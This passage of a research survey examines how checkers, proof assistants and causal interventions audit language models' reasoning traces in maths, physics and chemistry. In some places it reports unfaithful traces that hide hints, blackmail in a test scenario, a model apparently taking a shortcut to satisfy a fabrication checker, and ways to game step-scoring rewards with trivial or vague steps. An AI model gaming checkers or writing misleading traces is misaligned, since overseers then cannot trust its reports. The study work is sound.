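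Zheng and colleagues also report that, for most models, 12% to 14% of solutions had an answer within 10% of the correct value but scored below 70 for the reasoning. They describe these answers as reached through physically unjustified reasoning, but some of the solutions may only be poorly explained. Under the scoring rules, a solution with the right formula, inputs, units and arithmetic gets only 65 points if it scores zero for plausibility, stated assumptions, interpretation and presentation.

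### Assumptions, measured facts and missing steps

A program can test an assumption against a physical limit if the trace contains enough information. An engine that takes in heat at 1,000 K and releases it at 300 K can turn at most 70% of the heat into work. A checker given these temperatures would reject an assumed efficiency of 80%, but it would accept both 25% and 60%. Which of those is right depends on the engine, which the question doesn't describe.

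A program can check measured facts against a database, but it has to match the conditions. The value of 1,367 kJ/mol applies when the water produced by combustion ends up as a liquid. In an engine's exhaust, the water usually leaves as vapor, which lowers the heat to about 1,235 kJ/mol and the height to 6.8 m at the same efficiency. Both heat values are correct for their conditions, so a lookup that ignores the state of the water could accept the wrong one for this problem or reject the right one.

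The ethanol trace never mentions the state of the water, so a line-by-line checker finds nothing to reject. A proof assistant can catch an omission when the missing piece is a logical condition. Suppose a trace solves *x*² = 3*x* by dividing both sides by *x* and gives 3 as the only solution. Lean would require a proof that *x* isn't zero, and trying to prove this would reveal the omitted solution, 0. No similar procedure can list every physical effect that a trace leaves out. In the example of lifting a mass, someone has to decide whether the cable's weight and the pulley's friction matter.

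Asking the model to write down more of its assumptions gives a checker more to test. In Zheng and colleagues' study, stating and justifying assumptions was the weakest part of the solutions for every model with detailed scores. They then told the models to follow seven steps, which included naming the physical regime, justifying the formula and listing the inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2, while its score for choosing the right formula rose only from 1.62 to 1.64. The instructions closely matched the scoring criteria, so part of the improvement was expected. Although the model's choices were not noticeably better, having more of them stated still helps an auditor, because a program can test a stated condition.

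### Vague wording and planning talk

A checker could check the claim "the method is practical" if someone defined "practical", for example as costing less than a certain amount per lift. The result would apply to that definition, which may not be what the writer meant. The ethanol question, "How high could the heat lift the mass?", is also vague. It could mean the height a typical engine would achieve or the maximum that energy conservation allows, which is 30 m. A checker can confirm the arithmetic for both answers but can't determine which one the person wanted.

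Planning sentences mainly distort the coverage figure. If the model had added three sentences such as "let me find the heat first", coverage of the ethanol trace would have dropped from four lines in nine to four in twelve, although the checkers would have returned verdicts on the same claims. Leaving such sentences out of the denominator gives a fairer figure.

A filter that removes planning sentences can mistakenly remove claims that need checking. For example, "The type of engine doesn't matter, so I'll start with the heat" sounds like a plan, but its first half is a false claim that affects the answer. If the filter discards the whole sentence, no checker receives that claim.

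## Whether the formal statement means what the step said

A verdict counts toward coverage even if the checker checked a different claim from the one in the trace. Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement and never receives the English sentence. If the translation is wrong, the kernel can work correctly and still certify something the model didn't write.

### Statements that are too weak, too strong, circular or about the wrong objects

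Suppose a trace contains the step "The square has an area of 9, so its side *x* is 3." The table shows one good translation and four bad ones.

| Formal statement | Problem | Can Lean prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| If *x* is a positive real number and *x*² = 9, then *x* = 3 | None | Yes |
| If *x* is a positive real number and *x*² = 9, then *x* < 4 | Too weak | Yes |
| If *x* is a real number and *x*² = 9, then *x* = 3 | Too strong | No, *x* could be −3 |
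| If *x*² = 9 and *x* = 3, then *x* = 3 | Assumes its conclusion | Yes |
| If *x* is a natural number and *x*² = 9, then *x* = 3 | Different objects | Yes |

Lean can accept a wrong step if the formal statement is weaker than the step. If the trace had given the side as 3.5, a translator could still have written *x* < 4, and Lean would have accepted it. If the translator adds the trace's own result as a premise, Lean will accept any result, even *x* = 5. If the translator declares the side a natural number, Lean would also prove that no square has an area of 10.

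A statement that is too strong does less harm. If Lean proves it, the original step is also true. If Lean can't prove it, the auditor may reject a correct step. Some statements in Liu and colleagues' Lean system went unproved because they were too strong.

The most literal translation is sometimes wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Taken word for word, this is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. A good translator adds the premise that the set isn't empty, which mathematicians take for granted. But a translator that is allowed to add sensible premises might also add one that needed justification in the trace.

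Other errors come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a statement can look right on paper and mean something else in Lean. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts translation errors into 28 categories, one of which covers arithmetic on whole numbers.

### Quantum operators translated as numbers

*FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) presents 200 university-level physics problems with Lean proofs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code, and a physicist had them revise it when it didn't match the text well enough. Every proof compiles, but a language model acting as judge rated only 72% of the formal statements as preserving the logic of the original.

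One problem concerns the quantum harmonic oscillator, a model of a vibrating particle. The particle's position *q* and momentum *p* are operators, so the order of multiplication matters. In suitable units, *qp* − *pq* = *i*. The number operator *N*, which counts the particle's units of vibrational energy, is ½(*q* − *ip*)(*q* + *ip*). Multiplying this out while keeping the order gives:

```
N = ½(q² + iqp − ipq + p²)
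  = ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq))
  = ½(q² + p² − 1)
```

The last line uses *qp* − *pq* = *i* and *i*² = −1.

The Lean theorem declares *q* and *p* as complex numbers. For numbers, *qp* equals *pq*, so the middle terms cancel and *N* = ½(*q*² + *p*²), without the −½ in the correct formula. The oscillator's energy is ½(*q*² + *p*²), which is *N* + ½ by the correct formula, so the particle has some energy even when *N* is 0. The Lean version would make the lowest energy zero.

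A physicist could easily miss the error, because the theorem stops before the last simplification and still contains both middle terms in the correct order. But Lean would also have accepted them in the wrong order, which for operators changes the −1 to +1. A checker that used this translation would accept a trace with the wrong result ½(*q*² + *p*²) and couldn't prove the right one. A faithful translation would place *q* and *p* in an algebra where order matters and add *qp* − *pq* = *i* as a premise.

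Meadows and colleagues sort the differences between text and code into four patterns, which can overlap within one proof.

| Pattern | Example | What Lean verified | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse | A quantum state, which is a vector, becomes a single complex number | A number times its conjugate is its size squared | Over 75% of quantum mechanics proofs |
| Abstraction elevation | A potential energy that requires an integral along a path | *x* − 0 = *x* | About 25% of all proofs |
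| Proof strategy substitution | The text differentiates a function directly, while Lean uses the fact that equal functions have equal derivatives | The intended result, by another route | About 33% |
| Implicit premise selection | Lean needs the unstated condition that a denominator isn't zero | The intended result, with its conditions stated | About 25% |

They consider only the last pattern clearly beneficial, and it rarely occurs alone.

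Their translation of Gauss's law for gravity comes close to assuming its conclusion. The text derives the law by integrating an equation over a volume and converting the result into an integral over the surface. The Lean version represents the three integrals as plain numbers *S*, *V*₁ and *V*₂. It assumes *V*₁ = 4π*G* × *V*₂ and *S* = *V*₁, and concludes that *S* = 4π*G* × *V*₂. Lean only has to substitute one equation into the other, so a trace with an error in an integral could pass.

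Meadows and colleagues blame these errors mainly on Lean's standard library, which doesn't directly support vector calculus or the notation of quantum mechanics. Better libraries should reduce the errors, at least when the translator uses them.

### How often a valid statement has the wrong meaning

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and test its own code produced 198 statements that compiled, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these (27%) didn't match the text.

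When GPT-5.2 had no other tools, feedback from Lean raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number that two model judges accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the judges' test also rose, from 9 to 76. An error message shows only that the code is invalid, and a model can remove the error by changing what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got about 95% of the statements to compile in a single attempt. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two other models reviewed the rejections more closely and classified only four as translation errors. The two translating models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Even so, mistranslation of standard textbook statements seems to have become rare.

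### Whether the translation keeps the structure of the proof

Each step in a proof relies on particular earlier steps, and a formal translation can lose these connections even if it translates every statement correctly. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the third step of a written proof uses the second. The prover had access to all earlier results and derived the third step from the first, so the check would have missed an error in how the text got from the second step to the third.

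Their system has a model draw a graph of which steps depend on which. It then translates each step as a separate lemma and gives the prover only the facts that the graph allows. To measure the result, they compute a ProofScore:

```
ProofScore = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ cᵢ sᵢ
```

Here *n* is the number of steps. For step *i*, *f* is a model judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well the statement preserves the step's meaning, *c* is 1 if the Lean code and its proof compile, and *s* is 1 if the step depends on the right earlier steps. Suppose all four steps of a proof compile, but one has an *f* of 0.5 and another depends on the wrong earlier step. If all the other values are 1, the ProofScore is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.63.

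On 184 undergraduate problems, the system scored 0.545 with the graph enforced and 0.417 without it. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and a step-by-step method modeled on Hu and colleagues' StepProof scored 0.072. The last two scores are low mainly because the code seldom compiled, so they are weak evidence about structure. Comparing the system with and without the enforced graph is more useful, but the comparison favors the enforced graph, which automatically gets full marks for structure.

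Translation was the largest source of failure. In the best configuration, 38.9% of steps failed because of the translation and only 5.6% because the prover couldn't finish the proof. About 94% of the translated steps compiled, so roughly a third of all steps had Lean code that compiled but that the judge considered unfaithful to the original step.

### Translators that correct the trace

Auditors care most about false steps, and these are the hardest to translate faithfully. A false step has no Lean proof, so a model that has to produce a working proof must change the step or fail.

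In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof and the theorem is true, but the original written argument is still wrong.

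Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often this happens. They took 744 problems with proofs and made 2,637 small edits, each changing a number or symbol or deleting the reason for a step. Seven models then translated the edited texts: four theorem provers with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which are designed to translate proofs. The table shows how often the translation kept an edit to the proof in the competition and course problems of the miniF2F collection, as a percentage of outputs that clearly matched either the edited or the original text.

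| Translator | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four theorem provers | 5–10 | 3–8 | 19–43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| ProofBridge | 39 | 45 | 14 |
| ProofFlow | 33 | 27 | 29 |

In one case, the edited proof contained the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean.

The test with deleted reasons is too strict for an audit, because a prover that finds the missing reason has still shown that the claim is true. The changed numbers and symbols are a real problem, because the checker may accept a step that the trace got wrong. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, so the models might do better if told to preserve errors. ProofBridge kept about 80% of edits made to the theorem itself, which suggests that translating each step as a separate statement, as Liu and colleagues do, may be safer than translating a whole proof.

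Gui and colleagues also rephrased the problems and proofs without changing their meaning. Depending on the wording, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 translated between 1.2% and 12.7% correctly, and Gemini between 17.2% and 22.5%. A verdict can therefore depend partly on how the trace is worded.

Silent repair is also a problem in teaching. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports the result in plain language. They want the translation to keep a student's mistakes, because if the tool silently corrected them, the student couldn't tell whether it had correctly interpreted and checked the original reasoning.

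A formal proof can also differ from a written proof that may be correct. In 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with Lean code, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues found needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the written lemma is wrong. The weaker version was enough for Lean to verify the main theorem, but readers who want to rely on the written lemma still have to check it.

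### Checking the mathematics and validating the physics

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) separates three questions about a formalized physics step: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physical argument, and whether the assumptions suit the system being studied. A proof assistant checks only the first. The other two require scientific judgment and sometimes an experiment, and the third must be checked even if the translation is perfect.

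In one Lean example, a particle consists of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. Its kinetic energy is defined as ½*mv*², and Lean checks a proof that this is never negative. If someone had mistakenly defined the energy as *mv*², Lean would have accepted a proof of the same theorem. The formula ½*mv*² is also wrong for particles moving close to the speed of light. For a proton at 90% of that speed, it gives less than a third of the kinetic energy, but the theorem still holds.

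Krippendorf and colleagues suggest testing a definition by proving facts that should follow from it, such as known special cases and limits. Some facts are better tests than others. If a definition of kinetic energy left out the ½ in ½mv², proving that the energy quadruples when the speed doubles wouldn't reveal the mistake, but trying to prove that the energy equals the work needed to bring the particle up to speed from rest would. They also warn of theorems that have impressive names but follow directly from a definition. For example, someone could define energy as a quantity that never changes and then "prove" that it is conserved.

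Formalization can still help with the physics, because it makes people write down their assumptions. One project found that a stability condition in a widely cited particle physics paper from 2006 missed some edge cases.

### Translating back and translating twice

In back-translation, a model translates the Lean statement into English, and someone compares the result with the original step. Wang and colleagues point out that this can hide errors. The Lean theorem about the oscillator has "number_operator" in its name, so a model might well describe *q* and *p* as operators even though the code declares them as numbers. Bastounis and colleagues add that the English version may be unfaithful to the Lean code, so it also has to be checked against the code.

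Back-translation works better when the person reading it wrote the original step. *LeanSide* (Guo and colleagues) shows how the system interpreted each step to the students who wrote them, who can tell whether that is what they meant. Someone auditing a model's trace can't judge this as reliably. Asking the model that wrote the trace doesn't solve the problem, because it may approve a version that corrects its mistake.

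A second option is to translate the step several times and try to prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted as faithful. An automatic method proved 113 pairs equivalent (62%) and couldn't decide the rest. Most of the undecided pairs were probably equivalent too, so treating a missing proof as disagreement would reject many good translations. Equivalence is also weak evidence that the translations are faithful when the translators share a misunderstanding. For example, if two versions both wrongly declare *q* and *p* as complex numbers, they can be provably equivalent even though both misstate the step.

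### Human review

A reviewer needs to read only the formal statement and its definitions, since Lean checks the proof, but this is still difficult. One textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' study is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. By convention, Lean defines the "inverse" of a matrix without an inverse as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translated statement but doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

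Reference translations that researchers use as answer keys contain errors too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI agents audited 161 Lean specifications for programming tasks. The agents flagged 80 of them at least once, and 21 misrepresented the task altogether. Some of the flags may be false alarms. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a textbook exercise whose reference translation contains the wrong sum.

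The amount of work also limits human review. Someone auditing a thirty-step trace has to compare each of the thirty formal statements with the sentence it formalizes.

### Traces written in a formal language from the start

If a model writes its reasoning steps in Lean, the checker checks them exactly as written, with no translation that could weaken a claim or repair an error. But the question is usually in English, and the model has to turn it into a formal statement before it can start.

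A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. If a model writes 14.40 = 0.6 × *p* instead of 14.40 = 0.4 × *p*, Lean will accept a proof that the original price was $24, because every step is valid and the only error is in how the model translated the question into an equation. Similarly, a sound MolLean trace may leave out part of the written description and end in the wrong molecule.

Writing the trace in Lean therefore leaves a smaller problem, which is whether the formal statement matches the question. A reviewer has to compare one statement with the question, instead of comparing every step with its translation, and read any definitions the statement uses. In physics, the definitions can be the hardest part. If many models are given the same question, they can all use the same reviewed statement.

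Some questions have no single correct formal version. One programming task in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether a single-digit month is acceptable. The source may also be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems in Lean, lists typos and mathematical errors in the original text among the causes of its faulty statements. In such cases, the person who asked the question has to decide what it means before a checker can help.

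## Whether the checked claims bear on the answer

Even when a formal statement matches a step exactly and the checker accepts it, the model may have reached its answer some other way. Many people who build checkers treat verified steps as a reason to trust the answer, and Perrier argues further that a well-typed program certifies a faithful trace. Critics reply that a model can write true steps that contribute little to its answer.

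Verified steps can still be evidence that an answer is correct. On Feng and colleagues' logic puzzles, traces that passed had correct answers more often than traces in general. That difference would be useful even if the model never used the steps to reach its answer. But an auditor who wants to know why a model gave an answer needs to find out whether it relied on the steps.

### How a program finds fabricated chemistry

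Li and colleagues found that chemistry traces often describe parts a molecule doesn't have, and they also tested whether such claims affect the answer. They studied three models trained for chemistry (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0) and one general reasoning model on 12 tasks, including writing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule and proposing ingredients for a product.

A program searches each trace for words from a fixed list of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule, including synonyms. RDKit then looks for each group with a search pattern. In general, a claim counts as fabricated only if the group is absent from the question, the model's answer and, if the task has one, the reference answer. In one case, Chem-R gave exactly the right molecule but mentioned nitrogen atoms in its trace, although the molecule has none.

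A chemist who co-wrote the paper reviewed 257 of the extracted claims without seeing the program's verdicts and found that the program had read 249 of them correctly. Nobody measured how many claims the program missed. It ignores anything outside its list, such as an explanation of how a reaction proceeds.

On 3,300 molecule descriptions, 35% of Chem-R's reasoning traces contained at least one fabrication. Chem-R got 41% of the molecules exactly right, and about 31% of the traces for those correct answers contained a fabrication. These figures imply that about 37% of the traces for wrong answers did too, so a fabrication is very weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Guo and colleagues' chemistry benchmark showed a similar gap between answers and steps.

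The definition of a fabrication partly explains the weak link. Suppose a description calls for an amide, but the trace mentions an ester and the model then writes a molecule with an ester. The claim is false for the target molecule and may well have caused the error, but it doesn't count as fabricated because the model's answer does contain an ester. The measure therefore leaves out many false claims that a model acted on.

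### Changing a claim to see whether the answer changes

To test whether Chem-R used the claims in its trace, Li and colleagues took responses with correct answers, replaced the functional groups named in the trace with wrong ones, and had the model write its answer again. As a control, they replaced the original names with synonyms. They also replaced the whole trace with one about another molecule.

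| Change to Chem-R's trace | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for the functional groups | 2.3% |
| Wrong functional groups | 7% |
| Another molecule's trace | About 30% |

They then made the same kind of change to the question. Among the 669 responses with results for both changes, wrong groups in the trace flipped 5.1% of answers, compared with 41.3% for wrong groups in the question. Across three models and two sets of tasks, the share of answers flipped ranged from 1% to 11% for the trace and from 16% to 78% for the question.

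The high figures aren't a fault, because a model should change its answer when the question changes. They show that the functional groups matter to the answer and that the model mostly gets them from the question. This doesn't prove that the claims in the trace were useless, because a model that still has the question can disregard a claim that conflicts with it. But changing a group that the model had worked out for itself also had almost no effect on the probability of the correct answer, so the small effect of changing claims can't be explained only by their repeating the question.

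The 30% figure shows that the trace does affect the answer, and part of that effect seems to come from the SMILES strings that Chem-R drafts while it works. Among correct responses with such a draft, replacing it with a valid but wrong structure flipped 11.4% of the answers, twice the 5.7% for wrong functional groups. Most of these drafts were only fragments of the final molecule. The effect was just as large for traces that never contained the complete answer, so Chem-R wasn't just copying a finished molecule.

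ChemDFM-R drafted a SMILES string in only 8% of its correct traces, and in one analysis its answers were most sensitive to names, positions and ring systems. Li and colleagues conclude that a chemistry trace is a "hallucination-prone molecular scratchpad", in which a model drafts structures it may use and writes explanations it mostly doesn't use. However, a wrong draft left almost nine in ten of Chem-R's answers intact.

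### A model retrained to make true claims

Chem-R's original developers had trained it with rewards for correct answers. This stage did nothing for its claims, since the fabricated share was 22.1% before it and 22.6% after. Li and colleagues continued the training on 80,000 examples with a different reward:

```
reward = 0.1 × format
       + 0.4 × accuracy × clean
       + 0.4 × (1 − errors/100)
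       + 0.2 × verified groups
```

*Clean* is 1 if the checker finds no fabrication and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns nothing for accuracy if the trace contains a fabricated claim. *Errors* is a score from 0 to 100 for faults in the trace and the answer. The last term rewards the model for naming groups that RDKit can confirm, up to five.

The share of fabricated claims fell to 4.3%, with no measurable loss in task performance. Li and colleagues named the new model Chem-R-Faithful, but it is more faithful only in the sense that its claims about the molecule are more accurate. When the team repeated the interventions, the model's verbal claims affected its answers even less than before.

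| Change to the trace | Chem-R, answers that became wrong | Chem-R-Faithful, answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional groups | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Wrong SMILES draft | 11.4% | 31.9% |

The training made the explanations more accurate and the drafts more important. It also raised the share of traces that contain the complete answer from 14% to 22%. Li and colleagues suspect a shortcut in which the model settles on a structure early and then describes it, since a claim that fits the model's own answer can't count as fabricated. The description would be true without showing how the model found the structure.

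This was a single training run. The same checker supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so fabrications it can't detect may not have fallen as much. The comparison still shows why a checker's verdict can't settle the dispute, since the checker only measures whether statements are true. Only an intervention can show whether the model used them.

### Interventions outside chemistry

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

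| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a false step |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps matter more when a task is hard for the model. Some of the increase may come from fresh mistakes, which a model is more likely to make on a hard task when it has to rewrite the rest of a solution. However, the continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted wording, which suggests that the false step often caused the error.

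An edited sentence may also influence a model just because the model rereads it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore changed the model's internal activity instead of the text in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. Their problems chain together invented facts, such as that Blick's mentor is Dorn and Dorn's neighbor is Fesh. While the model processed the step "Dorn", they replaced its internal activity with activity recorded when the step was "Marl". If the model uses this step, its answer should switch from Dorn's neighbor to Marl's.

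With Qwen3-4B, the answer switched as predicted for 76.9% of steps. The same replacement at random positions produced the predicted switch in 11.3% of cases. Editing the text, which is the usual test, produced it in 88.2%, and so overstated how much the model relied on its steps. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones, so difficulty had the opposite effect from the one Jia and Mu found. Nearly every step in these puzzles is needed for the answer, so 76.9% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary traces would be.

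Another clue is when the model settles on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of nine models to estimate this point. The estimate agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the trace on 61.9% of steps, though the figure ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and the questions. In many of the mismatches, the model had apparently settled on its answer and was still writing. Replacing that later text left accuracy almost unchanged, so a checker could accept all of it without testing anything that produced the answer.

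A small model can even learn from traces that no checker would accept. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated school problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use. A model trained only on valid traces still wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. More than half of these invalid traces passed every format and arithmetic check but failed because their steps depended on one another incorrectly. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step can use the wrong one and still get the right number, and an algebra system would accept it.

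The table compares this model's accuracy with that of models trained on damaged traces. Neither of the other two models wrote a valid trace.

| Training traces | Problems like those in training | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Lightly scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

Lightly scrambling a trace leaves most of it readable, so the model may still have used its content. The model could still solve short problems when given traces from unrelated ones, apparently because it didn't need a trace for them. On the hardest problems, unrelated traces were almost no help, and the model scored close to the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero.

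### What a flipped answer shows

If a model reaches the same answer despite a false step, it may have read the step and corrected it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random text into the traces of nine reasoning models. The models usually recovered, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". A model may also have two independent ways to reach an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that removing a step from either one would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model does reason through its steps.

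Models may ignore artificial edits more readily than text they generated themselves. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took a test scenario in which models often resort to blackmail and added sentences to the reasoning to discourage it. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, but sentences with a similar message that the model generated at that point had a much larger effect. The wrong functional groups in the chemistry study were also artificial edits, so the range of 1% to 11% may understate how much the models used their claims.

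Other problems make the estimate too high. *Why2Speak* (2026) showed that disrupting the format of the reasoning can change a model's behavior regardless of content, so a fair test also needs a version with neutral filler. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that an edit may have a large effect only because it falls where the answer appears in the trace. Li and colleagues partly guarded against both problems with their synonym control and separate test of incomplete drafts.

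Interventions can also reveal influences that a trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A hint can influence the answer in this way by affecting which facts the model recalls and when it pauses to reconsider. A checker that tests each sentence separately could therefore accept the whole trace without detecting the hint's influence.

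### Computing the answer from the checked claims

If a program computes the answer from the checked claims, the answer has to depend on them. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks where a program could do this. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false and then gives a total score. If someone changes one of the marks, the score should change by that item's weight.

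Models often failed to change their answers when their traces were edited. When the largest model, Qwen3-235B, traced a short computer program and predicted its output, the prediction matched its own trace in 74% of cases. It matched the trace both before and after an edit in only 16%. Ignoring the edit was sometimes reasonable, since an edited trace could be false and the model could still read the program. But a person who corrects a trace can't count on the answer changing to match.

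Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the rubric, or other structure the task used, to a program that computed the answer. In most cases, the gap between the two measures fell below three percentage points. The program ensures only that the answer follows from the structure it receives. The model may still have marked a rubric item true for a reason that does not appear in its output.

### Whether outside auditors see the raw trace

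To intervene on a trace, researchers need its raw text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Somov and colleagues note that most closed models don't allow this. The experiments above therefore used open models, most of them much smaller than the leading models, and the results may not carry over to the leading ones.

Developers who use the leading closed models generally get at most a summary of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and newer models return no summary by default. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI also offers only an optional summary, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide for GPT-5.5. Documentation from Vercel, which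 resells access to models, also lists summaries for OpenAI's newer models. Google charges for the full trace of its Gemini models but returns only a summary.

Some outside organizations get more access. Puduppully and colleagues mention that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently analyzed the raw traces of a large group of agents.

Everyone else has to work from the summary, which adds another translation before the checker runs. The summarizing model may omit or correct a false step, or introduce an error that was not in the trace. An auditor can instead ask the model to include a full worked solution in its answer. The auditor then gets the complete text, but the model wrote it for the reader, and it may differ from the working that came before.

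### Claims and proofs that are useful even if the model didn't use them

Suppose a model identifies a compound as aspirin, and a toolkit accepts its claims that the molecule has nine carbons, an ester and a carboxylic acid. Even if the model simply recognized the compound, a chemist can use these facts, for example to rule out a candidate that has no acid group. But they don't prove that the compound is aspirin, because all three claims are also true of the molecules with the ester at either of two other positions on the ring. If the trace doesn't include the model's reason for choosing aspirin, the checked claims can't replace it.

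When the accepted claims imply the answer, it doesn't matter how the model found it. The model that found six consecutive primes by guessing still proved its answer by multiplying them. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be just as valid if the agents' traces were full of false statements, because the proof contains everything the kernel needs to check it.

Faithfulness matters again when an answer depends on the model's judgment. In the ethanol example, the height depends on the assumed efficiency of 25%. Suppose the model justifies that figure by describing a small gasoline engine, but actually chose 25% because the user had hinted at the answer. Even if the description is accurate, a reader who relied on it would be wrong about why the model chose that figure.

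## Training models on checker verdicts

Developers can also train a model on a checker's verdicts by rewarding it when the checker accepts its steps, which makes it more likely to write similar steps. Supporters see this as a way to get feedback on every step without paying human annotators. Critics expect the model to learn to satisfy the checker, which may not improve its reasoning.

### Why reward steps as well as answers

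Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method in which a model writes several traces for the same question. A program scores each trace, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes traces with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If the program scores only final answers and every trace has the correct one, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose instead that four traces have the correct answer, but a checker finds a bad step in two of them. Scores of 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.3 give results of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training favors the two traces with valid steps.

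Rewarding only final answers may still improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO with this reward favors correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to end in the right answer. But the effect can be weak, for example on true-or-false questions, where a model with bad reasoning is right about half the time by luck and training rewards those traces too.

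*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on answers alone raised its share of correct answers on logic puzzles from 46.0% to 91.3%. The share of traces that a model judge rated as having both a correct answer and valid reasoning rose from 9.0% to 22.0%. Among correct answers, the share with valid reasoning therefore rose only from about 20% to 24%. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, warn that reasoning can even become less accurate and less complete while answers improve.

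Pronesti, Belz and Hou argue in *Beyond Outcome Verification* that scoring the steps with a model judge invites bias and reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. A checker with fixed rules is harder to fool about a single claim, but the model can still exploit the rule that turns verdicts into a reward.

### Three ways to score a five-step trace

Suppose a checker accepts three steps of a trace, rejects one and can't decide one. The table shows the trace's score under three rules, and how each score changes if the model alters the trace.

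| Rule | Original trace | Five trivial steps added | Undecided step left out | Rejected step made too vague to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count: one point per accepted step | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty: one point per accepted step, minus one for every other step | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Share: accepted steps divided by decided steps | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

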